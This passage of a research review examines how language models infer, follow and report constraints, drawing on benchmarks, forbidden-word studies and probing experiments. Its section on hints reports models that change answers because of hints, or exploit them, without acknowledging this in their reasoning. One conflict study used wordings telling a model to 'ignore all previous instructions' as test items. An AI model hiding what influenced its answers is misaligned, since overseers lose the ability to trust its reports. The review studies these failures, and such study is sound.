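Not every such choice should count as a failure of reasoning. In one HOB pair, the person has to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs in the Active version and a desk lamp in the Removed version. Carrying the safe alone is impossible, but hiring movers for the lamp only wastes money. The right answer to an Active version often follows from what is physically possible, while the right answer to a Removed version depends on what people prefer. Human raters made the constrained choice 9.8% of the time in the Removed versions. Some of the models' higher rate may come from a bias toward the cautious option, although a model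 that chooses movers for the lamp still hasn't taken the weight into account.

Constraints that require an object to be present, as in the car-wash question, are also unusually hard. On Active scenarios, GPT-5.4 made the right choice in 47% of its answers for this type and 100% for the other four types. Pooled over the ten models, selectivity was 0.54 for presence constraints and between 0.72 and 0.78 for the others. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every Active presence scenario right, so the original failure is not common to all current models.

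Careful pairing seems to matter a lot. On HOB, GPT-OSS-120B did better on the loose rewrites (87.2%) than on the originals (70.6%), and the March version described this as consistent with genuine reasoning. On CORE-100, it did worse on the Removed versions (76.3%) than on the Active ones (87.4%). The scenarios and answer format also changed between the two benchmarks, but the reversal shows that the earlier conclusion wasn't secure.

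### Stating the constraint, and what carries over

Li and colleagues also tested prompts with an added clause that states the constraint outright, such as a remark that a couch is far too heavy to carry. With this clause, all ten models answered correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Accuracy rose for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from 100% to 99%. Llama 4 Scout gained 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 11. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains, since a neutral clause of the same length changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.1 points.

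This suggests that the weaker models often fail to infer the constraint but can apply it once someone states it. An instruction such as "keep the hotel bill under $500" already states its constraint, so low selectivity on CORE-100 is poor evidence that a model ignores stated limits.

High selectivity on this test doesn't carry over to travel planning either. DeepSeek R1 has the second-highest selectivity here, but it failed most of the TravelPlanner requests in Qi and colleagues' comparison. A clause about a heavy couch settles a choice between two options, whereas staying within a travel budget depends on every booking in the plan.

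The condition also lacks a Removed version with a similarly explicit clause, such as one saying the couch is light. A clause that pushed models toward the constrained action in every situation would produce the same rise in accuracy. The paired design would transfer easily to stated constraints, such as a hotel budget that is tight in one version and generous in the other.

### Prompts meant to help

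If models fail to infer the constraint, asking them to list what the goal requires might help. In March, Li and colleagues reported that such a prompt raised scores by 6 to 9 points for two of three models across all 500 HOB questions. The revised paper separates the questions with a constraint from those without. The figures here are changes in percentage points, and a question counts as correct only if all ten answers were right.

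| Model | All 500 questions | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +9.0 | +10.6 | +12.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +6.6 | −9.9 | +29.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.4 |

Llama 4 Scout's overall gain hides a loss on the very questions that the prompt was supposed to fix.

On CORE-100 the benefits nearly disappeared. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models: thinking step by step, listing preconditions, and breaking the goal into steps. In the twelve tests of selectivity, the only gain that remained significant after correction for multiple testing was DeepSeek R1's increase of 0.041 from breaking the goal into steps. Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on the Active versions, but it did have room on the Removed ones and didn't reliably improve.

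A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's rate of constrained choices in the Removed versions by 31 points. This is unsurprising, since the prompt suggests that a constraint applies.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reported that a structured reasoning prompt helps with the original question. In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the same prompt used alone produced "drive" in all 100 runs. Inside two longer prompts, it produced "drive" in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. No version of the question made walking correct, so the perfect score could come from a prompt that always produces "drive". But all 100 answers also mentioned that the car had to be there, which makes this explanation less likely. The drop inside longer prompts is the more useful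 result for developers, who seldom send an instruction alone.

### A judge that applied the missing constraint

Qwen3-32B, another language model, judged the free-form answers for HOB and was given the correct answer and a description of the constraint. Li and colleagues later tested how much such a description matters by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that the program had already parsed unambiguously. They used instructions like those for HOB. For the Removed versions, the description still stated the original constraint.

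The judge agreed with the program on only 25 of the 120 answers to Removed versions, but on all 360 answers in the other conditions. With neutral instructions, it agreed on all 480. The judge made the same kind of error as the models under test because its prompt described a constraint that no longer applied.

HOB's judge was better informed, since its notes on the rewritten questions specified that there was no constraint. Human annotators still agreed with it least on those questions.

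The error matters more for a companion paper, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which used Qwen3-32B to judge about 208,000 answers. It reports that prompts asking for careful reasoning cause serious harm when the constraint is absent. For each paper, the table shows the percentage-point increase in errors on the Removed versions when models were told to think step by step.

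| Model | CORE-100, read by a program | Companion paper, graded by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.3 | +40.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +1.3 | +56.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.3 | +46.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.5 | +63.7 |

The companion paper used earlier versions of the scenarios, so the comparison isn't exact, but judge error seems the most likely explanation for gaps this large. Its figures for longer reasoning also include an impossible accuracy of −0.02. Until someone regrades those answers, its claim that every prompt makes models apply absent constraints deserves little weight.

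### From choices to internal computation

Selectivity describes how a model's choices respond to a changed fact, but it can't show how the model arrived at them. A model with a selectivity of 0.8 may work out that the car has to be present, or it may have learned which phrases go with which actions. Low selectivity doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge either. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the task in 44% of cases. The researchers had selected the tasks to make models fail, so this rate is a poor guide to everyday use.

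Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell Active prompts from Removed ones. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open models. They take this as evidence that both models internally represent whether the constraint applies. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting the edited words.

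In their other experiment, they ran the model on a prompt that states the constraint, saved its activations at the last token of one layer, and copied them into a run where the constraint is only implied. In Qwen3-14B this raised the log-odds of the right answer from 1.40 to 7.78, which multiplies the odds by about 590. Copying the same kind of activations into Removed prompts lowered the log-odds of the right answer by only 0.84, so the copied state did not force the constrained answer everywhere. In GPT-OSS-20B the log-odds barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.42.

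They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the constraint but doesn't use it in the decision. That may be true, but they changed only one layer at one position, and they acknowledge that a wider intervention might work where this one failed.

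## Forbidden words and other rules that a program can check

If a prompt tells a model not to use the word "Paris", a program can check whether the answer contains it. An experimenter can delete the rule, run the prompt again and count how often the model avoids the word anyway. Subtracting this baseline from the compliance rate with the rule gives the rule's effect. Selectivity is similar in that it subtracts the rate at which a model makes the constrained choice when the constraint doesn't apply.

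The method only works for rules whose violation is visible in the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives "read each file individually" as an example of an instruction that a model can violate without the text showing it.

### Taboo with and without the ban

In the game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a word by describing it without using certain forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues gave 194 Italian cards to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and to GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran both with and without reasoning before the answer. One prompt asked only for a description of up to 30 words, and the other also banned the forbidden words and any words with the same root.

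| Model | Compliance without the ban | Compliance with the ban | Effect in percentage points | Share of the possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 57.2 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 47.5 | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 63.4 | 96% |

Gemma complied 91.2% of the time with the ban and 34.0% without it, so the ban raised compliance by 57.2 points. The last column shows this effect divided by the largest gain the ban could have produced, which for Gemma was 100 − 34.0 = 66.0 points.

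Subtracting the baseline also reduces the measured benefit of reasoning. With the ban in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B avoided the forbidden words 25.2 points more often when it reasoned. It also avoided them 9.3 points more often without the ban, so the ban's effect was only 15.9 points larger with reasoning. Some of that difference may come from a penalty on repeated tokens, which the researchers used only in the reasoning runs. In common software, this penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, where the ban lists the forbidden words.

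The scores also count a description as a failure if it contains the word to be guessed, although neither prompt forbade this. When GPT-OSS-20B did not reason, it used that word in 12.9% of descriptions without the ban and 3.1% with it, perhaps because the ban made it clear that the game was Taboo. If only the forbidden words and their relatives are counted, the ban raised compliance by 45.4 percentage points, from 29.9% to 75.3%.

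Candussio and colleagues also tried enforcing the ban with software that blocks forbidden words as the model writes. Between 82.0% and 98.5% of descriptions then passed, depending on the model and the version of the software, and most failures contained the word to be guessed. These rates are weak evidence of whether a model uses an instruction, because the software blocks the forbidden words for it.

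Another method steered Gemma's internal activations away from the forbidden concepts, with a prompt that didn't mention the ban. Compliance rose from 34.0% to 55.7%. Part of the gain may be accidental, because about 45% of the steered descriptions in the human evaluation switched languages, and a description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word.

### Rules with nothing to do

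Suppose the card for "carpenter" also banned the word "submarine". Nearly every description would comply with or without this rule, so its effect would be close to zero even for a perfectly obedient model. In general,

largest possible effect of a rule = 1 − compliance without the rule

If a model would meet a rule 97% of the time without being given it, adding the rule can't raise compliance by more than 3 percentage points, so a low score is correct. As with the hotel budget, testing whether the model follows the rule requires prompts where it would otherwise break it.

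Data from real projects are hard to interpret without this baseline. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared developers' written instructions for coding agents with the agents' code changes. Of 2,053 instructions, the agents followed 54.4% in every relevant change and 37.3% in none. The agents may have used some instructions and overlooked others, or the instructions may have had no effect and the agents' habits simply agreed with some and conflicted with others. Rerunning the same tasks with an instruction deleted would help to distinguish these explanations.

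### The pull toward a forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the baseline separately for each of 2,500 prompts. Each prompt, such as "The capital of France is ___", has one natural single-word answer. The prompts fall evenly into five categories: idioms, facts, common sense, creative prompts and surreal sentences. To check that the answer was clear, Rana had another language model answer each prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

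The test model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One version of each prompt asked for exactly one English word, and the other also banned the expected word. Rana calls the pull toward that word "semantic pressure" and defines it as the probability that the model answers with it when there is no ban:

P₀ = Σ over spellings v of P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The spellings include "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a space in front. The second factor, the probability that the word ends there, excludes longer words such as "Parisian". If a spelling has a probability of 0.90 and the word ends there with probability 0.98, that spelling contributes 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882.

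Rana then sampled 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place.

| Pressure without the ban | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The fitted curve is

probability of a violation = 1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

which rises from 5% at zero pressure to 45% at a pressure of 1, though individual prompts vary widely around it.

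It would be easy to conclude that the ban works best at low pressure, where about 95% of answers comply. But Rana also reports how much the ban lowered the word's probability, separately for prompts where the model's most probable answer obeyed the ban (successes) and prompts where it didn't (failures). Weighting these figures by the number of prompts gives the average reduction:

- Pressure of 0.8 and above: (465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19)/903 = 0.56
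- Pressure below 0.2: (942 × 0.02 − 62 × 0.41)/1,004 = −0.01

The ban therefore had a large effect in the group with lower compliance and almost no average effect in the group with higher compliance. Ranking the groups by compliance would wrongly suggest that the model uses the rule more in the second group.

This test is harsh because the prompt requires a one-word answer but bans the best one. Some violations may occur because the model prioritizes a correct answer over the ban.

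Rana also used the logit lens to trace where the ban takes effect in the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. This technique converts the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The expected word had almost no probability until layer 22. In high-pressure prompts where the ban failed, the word's final probability was 0.94 without the ban and 0.86 with it. In those where the ban worked, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22. The two groups separated only in layers 22 to 27.

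Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Here is how much the attention and feed-forward parts of the last layer each contribute to the forbidden word's score, for high-pressure prompts with the ban. Contributions are in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.

| Outcome | Feed-forward part | Attention part |
|---|---|---|
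| The ban works | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| The ban fails | +12.4 | −0.8 |

The feed-forward part pushes toward the forbidden word in both cases, but harder when the ban fails.

To test what causes the suppression, Rana copied the internal state at the position just before the answer from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying the state after any layer up to 17 changed almost nothing, because later layers could still get information about the ban from other positions. When the model had obeyed the ban, copying the state after layer 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07, compared with 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. The 0.38 is expected, because copying the final state restores the prediction made without the ban. The jump after layer 25 is more informative and suggests that the last two layers apply most of the suppression. These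 results come from one model giving one-word answers.

### When naming a word makes it more likely

A ban has to include the word it forbids, and language models often repeat words from their prompts. The ban can therefore lead a model to use a fitting word it wouldn't otherwise have produced. Rana found that the ban had raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2% of failures, compared with 12.8% of successes. In the 62 failures at low pressure, the average increase was 0.41.

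The instruction clearly influenced those answers, but in the wrong direction. A score that ignores signs, like Hackmann and colleagues' word scores, would be the same for this increase as for a reduction of the same size.

Rana describes this priming as the typical failure at low pressure, but that is close to true by definition. If a word starts with a probability below 0.2, it will rarely become the model's most probable answer unless the ban raises its probability. The increases are real, because Rana read the probabilities directly from the model. However, only about 6% of low-pressure prompts failed this way.

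Attention weights from the failures alone would have given a misleading explanation. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes.

Rana suggests bans that don't name the word, such as "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test them systematically. Testing a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it would show how much of the increase comes from the mention alone.

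### What a ban on commas does to the rest of the answer

A model that obeys a rule can also change much that the rule doesn't cover. In the Taboo study, the ban made it harder to guess words from Gemma's descriptions. When Gemma was the guesser, the first token of the right word was among its ten most probable guesses for 24.7% of cards without the ban and 11.3% with it. Some loss is natural because the forbidden words are often the best clues, but people guessed 85% to 95% of words from other people's descriptions under the Taboo rules, compared with 23% from the models' descriptions when the ban was in the prompt.

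Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, studied rules that should barely limit an answer's content. They added one of eight bans to 40 requests, such as explaining how vaccines work. GPT-4o compared each answer with one written without the ban and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Here are the results for five of the bans on two small models.

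| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B: obeyed | Llama 3.1 8B: change in thoroughness | Qwen2.5 7B: obeyed | Qwen2.5 7B: change in thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 99.2% | −31.0% | 97.5% | −71.0% |
| Colons | 65.8% | −28.3% | 96.7% | −44.3% |
| Semicolons | 100.0% | −25.6% | 83.3% | −41.5% |
| The word "the" | 92.5% | −24.2% | 99.2% | −50.7% |
| Bullet points and lists | 100.0% | −16.8% | 100.0% | −18.4% |

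The seven instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) each lost an average of between 17% and 48% across the eight bans. Larger size didn't prevent the loss, as Llama 3.3 70B lost 34.7%, compared with 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The semicolon ban made the answers much less thorough, though it may have hardly changed compliance, since many explanations contain no semicolons anyway. A rule can therefore have little effect on compliance and still change the rest of the answer a lot. An attribution score based on length or wording would include that change, and someone might mistake the score for evidence that the model needed the rule to avoid semicolons.

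The models can write fuller answers under these bans if they first write freely and then rewrite the answer to obey the ban. Asked to explain vaccines without the word "the", Qwen2.5 7B wrote 55 words, compared with 323 using this two-step method and 402 without the ban. Across ten requests and two bans, the two-step method preserved 96% of the original length for Llama, 91% for Mistral 7B and 59% for Qwen, while writing under the ban from the start preserved 49%, 52% and 13%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the short answers come from poor planning under the ban rather than an inability to comply well.

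They blame instruction tuning, which they think ties good answers to a few familiar templates. Under the same bans, the untuned versions of three models changed by between −11% and +7%. That supports their view, although the untuned versions also wrote less thorough answers to begin with, which left less room for a decline.

The paper's claim about lost facts is weaker. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in answers written without a ban and found only 49.8% of them in the answers written under one. But two answers to the same request would differ even if neither had a ban. When Mistral had to avoid lists, its answers were 5.5% longer than the originals and GPT-4o judged them only 2.8% less thorough, yet they preserved 59.2% of the claims. Ordinary variation may account for many of the missing claims. Comparing two answers written without a ban would give the right baseline, just as rerunning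 an unmasked prompt gives the noise floor for word masking.

The human ratings are better evidence of a real loss. Ten evaluators compared answers without knowing which had been written under a ban, and they rated those answers lower for thoroughness, by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama and 46.9% for Qwen. Ratings for readability fell less.

Someone who graded each answer separately could easily miss this. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Llama's scores fell by only 3.5% on average when the judge saw one answer at a time, but by 23.4% when it saw both. The scales differ slightly because the separate grades also covered clarity, but a short answer probably looks adequate until the judge sees a fuller one beside it.

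Ordinary business instructions had similar effects. Telling Qwen to leave out openings like "Certainly!" shortened its average answer from 448 words to 113 and reduced its thoroughness by 40.4%. The model may have taken this as a request to be brief. That would be a reasonable guess, but the developer might not expect shorter, less thorough answers.

### Up to twelve rules at once

Developers often give a model several rules at once. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) proposes measuring compliance with pairs of constraints as well as single ones, to show how strongly the constraints interact. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that include a forbidden word, an exact number of sentences and a ban on digits. Programs checked the answers, and another program removed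 most of the rule combinations that were impossible to satisfy.

With one rule, the models complied 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they met each rule 40.7% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, and was the only model to meet every rule in at least half its answers when given six rules. Twelve of the 15 models met every rule in less than half their answers with three rules or fewer.

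Whether this fall is steeper than independent failures would produce depends on which rates are used. Raising each model's average rate to the eighth power, as for independent steps in a plan, and then averaging over the 15 models gives two predictions for eight rules.

| | Answers that meet all eight rules |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, using the rates for prompts with one rule | 15% |
| Measured | 5.7% |
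| Independent failures, using the rates for prompts with eight rules | 1.5% |

The models meet all the rules together less often than their success rates on single rules would predict, because each rule becomes harder to meet when there are others. But they do so more often than their success rates on individual rules within eight-rule prompts would predict, because failures tend to occur in the same answers. These predictions ignore differences between the types of rule, but GPT-5.5 shows the same clustering. With six rules, it met each one 85.8% of the time. If failures were independent, it would have met all six 39.9% of the time (0.858⁶), but it did so at least half the time.

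Vasileva also compares how often models follow every rule in a prompt with how often they would if each rule failed independently, and finds that the actual rate is higher than predicted with few rules and approaches the prediction as rules are added. But the two rates differ by 26 percentage points even for prompts with one rule, where they should be identical, apparently because the prediction uses each rule's average success rate over prompts with any number of rules.

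The correlations between pairs of rules were weak, averaging 0.067 on a scale where 1 means that two rules always fail together. The strongest were between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with only four sentences breaks both a rule requiring five sentences and a rule that the first letters of the sentences spell "DREAM". Particular rules showed little sign of interfering with each other.

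Part of the fall may come from limits on output length. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was allowed more tokens, its success rate dropped below half at five rules instead of three. Asking models to plan before writing didn't help consistently. Giving them five attempts helped, but only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, so a model that fails on a prompt tends to fail on it again.

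Adding more rules hardly reduced compliance with some of them. The models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 87.4% of the time with eight or more. Vasileva attributes this to the rule needing no continuous tracking, unlike counting words. But many words would not appear in an essay about renewable energy anyway, so the rule may also have had little effect. Compliance rates need to be compared with how often a model would pass without the rule. For example, the models met a rule that the word count be divisible by some number 24% of the time when it was the only rule. If that number were four, a model that ignored the rule would pass about 25% of the time.

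## What models say and represent about the instructions they follow

Suppose a developer's system prompt requires answers in JSON, a structured data format, but a user asks for plain prose and the model writes prose. If the developer deletes the JSON instruction and runs the request again, the model still writes prose, so a test that scores an instruction by how much deleting it changes the output gives this one a zero. The model may never have registered the instruction, or it may have registered it and followed the user's request instead. To find out which, one could ask the model or look at its internal activations.

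### Hints that change the answer

Most tests of models' own accounts use hints. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, built on that method:

1. Ask a question without a hint. In their example, the model correctly names the Mississippian culture as the temple-mound builders.
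2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the Hohokam culture. Keep the case only if the model switches to B.
3. Have another model judge whether the written reasoning credits the professor with the switch. Merely repeating the professor's opinion doesn't count.

acknowledgement rate = switches whose reasoning credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained for long reasoning, credited the professor in 59% of its switches. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks that training, did so in 7%. When the hint was a user's follow-up, "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

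*CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, and only questions that the model answers correctly without them, so if the model switches its answer, the hint is the likely cause. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model choosing among only four options can pick the hinted one by guessing.

A 2025 Anthropic study tested six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA exam collections. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they still mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

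Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its switches, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's standard was probably looser, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

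The method of judging makes a large difference. Young also used a keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
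| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts a phrase like "the professor believes" even if the reasoning then gives other grounds for the answer.

Chance switches also affect the acknowledgement rates, because Young compared a single run with each hint against a single run without it. Models switched to the target option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3.1%) with a sixth hint, which only moved that option to position A. That is within the 1% to 5% of answers that Chua and Evans found to change for reasons unrelated to the hint. If 3.1% of answers also switched by chance when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, then 186 of those 650 switches were unrelated to the hint. The acknowledgement rate among the rest could be as high as 50%, rather than 35.5%.

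Models mention hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, so someone who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint. By keywords alone, the average rate was about 87.5% for the reasoning and 28.6% for the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

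Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, Gemma 3 4B had a probability of nearly 0.9 of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. But a rate of 13% per explanation would produce this result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), and at that rate a reader of one explanation would miss the hint 87% of the time. Their stronger evidence comes from a test in which they replaced the whole written reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers whose reasoning had not mentioned the hint, so the reasoning affected those answers even though it omitted the hint.

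*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates the two routes by altering a hint in the prompt or in the written reasoning and measuring which change shifts the answer more. In arithmetic problems where 75% of the training hints were correct, ordinary reinforcement learning made answers depend increasingly on the hint in the prompt. This is a direct effect in the sense used for plans, so the written reasoning is a poor guide to the hint's influence.

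Asking models directly also has problems. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) asked 11 models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and in the ordinary condition they said yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta infers that the models had chosen not to report the hint, but they could have found it by rereading the prompt when asked. When told in advance to report hints, models did so in every trial of the main experiment, but also in 68.2% of trials that contained no hint. The 68.2% may be too high, because the program that counted reports searched for words such as "hint", which also appear in "I see no hints". In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers inserted a reason for omitting an item into models' reasoning, and the models rarely gave that reason when asked about the omission.

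### Crediting something that made no difference

Hint experiments take cases where the hint probably changed the model's answer and measure how often the model fails to mention it. The reverse happens in the Lisbon plan, which cites a budget even though the model would have picked the same hotel under any budget. No published experiment appears to have measured how often models attribute their answer to a stated constraint that had no effect on it.

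The closest evidence concerns suggestions from users. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, had models end each answer with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". They ran each question with a suggested answer, then four times without it. The suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. It counted as non-influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They dropped the remaining cases.

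Nine of eleven frontier models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it influenced them. The other two credited it more often.

| Model | Credits an influential suggestion | Credits a non-influential suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 32 points |

The difference is analogous to selectivity. GPT-5 mini looks open about its influences if one checks only the cases where the suggestion mattered, but its statement is almost no evidence of whether the suggestion mattered.

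With only four runs, some labels will be wrong. Suppose a suggestion has no effect and the model gives the suggested answer 30% of the time. When the model's answer matches the suggestion, there is a 65% chance that at most one of the four other runs will match too, in which case the suggestion will count as influential. A model that correctly reports "none" would then be marked wrong.

Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers after correcting only the final line to match the four runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, rose from 0.49 to 0.86 (guessing gives 0.50). A version trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of information worse, so the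 method may not carry over to constraints, which the training did not include.

In a similar experiment on budgets, the experimenter would run each request again twice, once without the limit and once with the limit set below the price of the chosen hotel. The second run is needed because removing the limit may not change the choice of a model that follows it. The experimenter would then keep the requests where the hotel stays the same both times, and count how many of the original answers attribute the choice to the budget. "This hotel is within your budget" shouldn't count, because it is true whatever caused the choice.

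### Rules that a model obeys but doesn't list

Some constraints can't be deleted from a prompt because the model learned them in training, as the fine-tuned planners did with the rules of BlocksWorld. Reliable self-reports would be especially useful for these constraints. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes, without stating the ban in any prompt.

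One version learned by imitating its own recipes, in which a program had replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute. The other learned by reinforcement, with a reward equal to the share of the five banned ingredients missing from the recipe. Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits all five when choosing its own ingredients | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
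| Names at least one when describing a chef's ingredients | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Average number listed as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one after being told it was trained to avoid some | 65.0% | 19.0% | 18.7% |

Compliance rose sharply, but the ability to state the rules did not. Agarwal concludes, as the second row suggests, that training suppressed the ingredient names themselves, regardless of who was supposed to be cooking. A model can't list garlic as forbidden without writing "garlic". Adding 20 examples in which the model names all five ingredients left the third row at 0.16 for the imitation version.

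But the paper's description of this as a loss of reporting ability is misleading, because the untrained model had no ban to report. It chose at least one of the five ingredients for 96% of dishes. When it was told, falsely, that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, it still named one or more of the five in 65% of its responses, describing a constraint it didn't have. The scale in the third row is also harsher than it looks, because the question asked only for ingredients that a traditional chef would put in that dish, and few dishes contain all five.

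Agarwal also reports that the model predicts its own behaviour fairly well for individual dishes. Its predictions of which ingredients it would use matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best probe of its activations and 77.4% for a rule that always guesses each ingredient's usual status. However, recipes in this comparison omitted garlic only 19% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that over 90% of the trained models' recipes contained none of the five ingredients. The comparison may describe a model that hadn't learned the ban, so it is weak evidence that a trained model can report its rules indirectly.

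Agarwal acknowledges that the study covered one small model, five rules and one subject, used a single wording for each test, and had no human check of the word matching. An ingredient may also be missing from a recipe because the dish never needed it, and a probe could learn this from the name of the dish.

### When two instructions conflict

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts like the one over JSON. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as past against present tense, and programs to check which one an answer follows. In the main condition, the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message the other. They tested each pair both ways round, on 50 tasks and with 25 combinations of wording, some of which told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

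Putting each instruction in a pair in the system prompt in turn guards against mistaking accidental compliance for real compliance. When the pair is all capitals and normal capitalisation, a model that ignored both instructions and wrote normally would match the system prompt exactly half the time.

Each of the eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96%. To test the effect of the system prompt, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. Moving one instruction to the system prompt increased how often the model followed it by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, but decreased this by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

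They then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, to predict which instruction the model would follow. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the instruction pair, the wording and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 0.80, so the activations seem to add 17 points.

Some of that gap may arise because the simpler classifier is a weak baseline. As described, it adds up separate effects for the pair and for the assignment, so it can't represent cases where the winner depends on the combination of the two, such as when a model prefers prose to JSON whoever asks for it. The probes also generalised poorly across categories of instruction. On Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on one category averaged 0.50 and 0.56 on the others.

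A probe that predicts which instruction wins doesn't show that the activations contain the losing one. Changing the activations is a better test. For four of the pairs, the researchers averaged the probe directions associated with the system prompt winning, one per pair, and added the resulting vector to Llama's activations after layer 12. Among coherent answers, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that separated the two outcomes most cleanly raised compliance to only 15.6%, so a probe can be accurate without finding anything that controls the choice.

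### Never registered, or overruled

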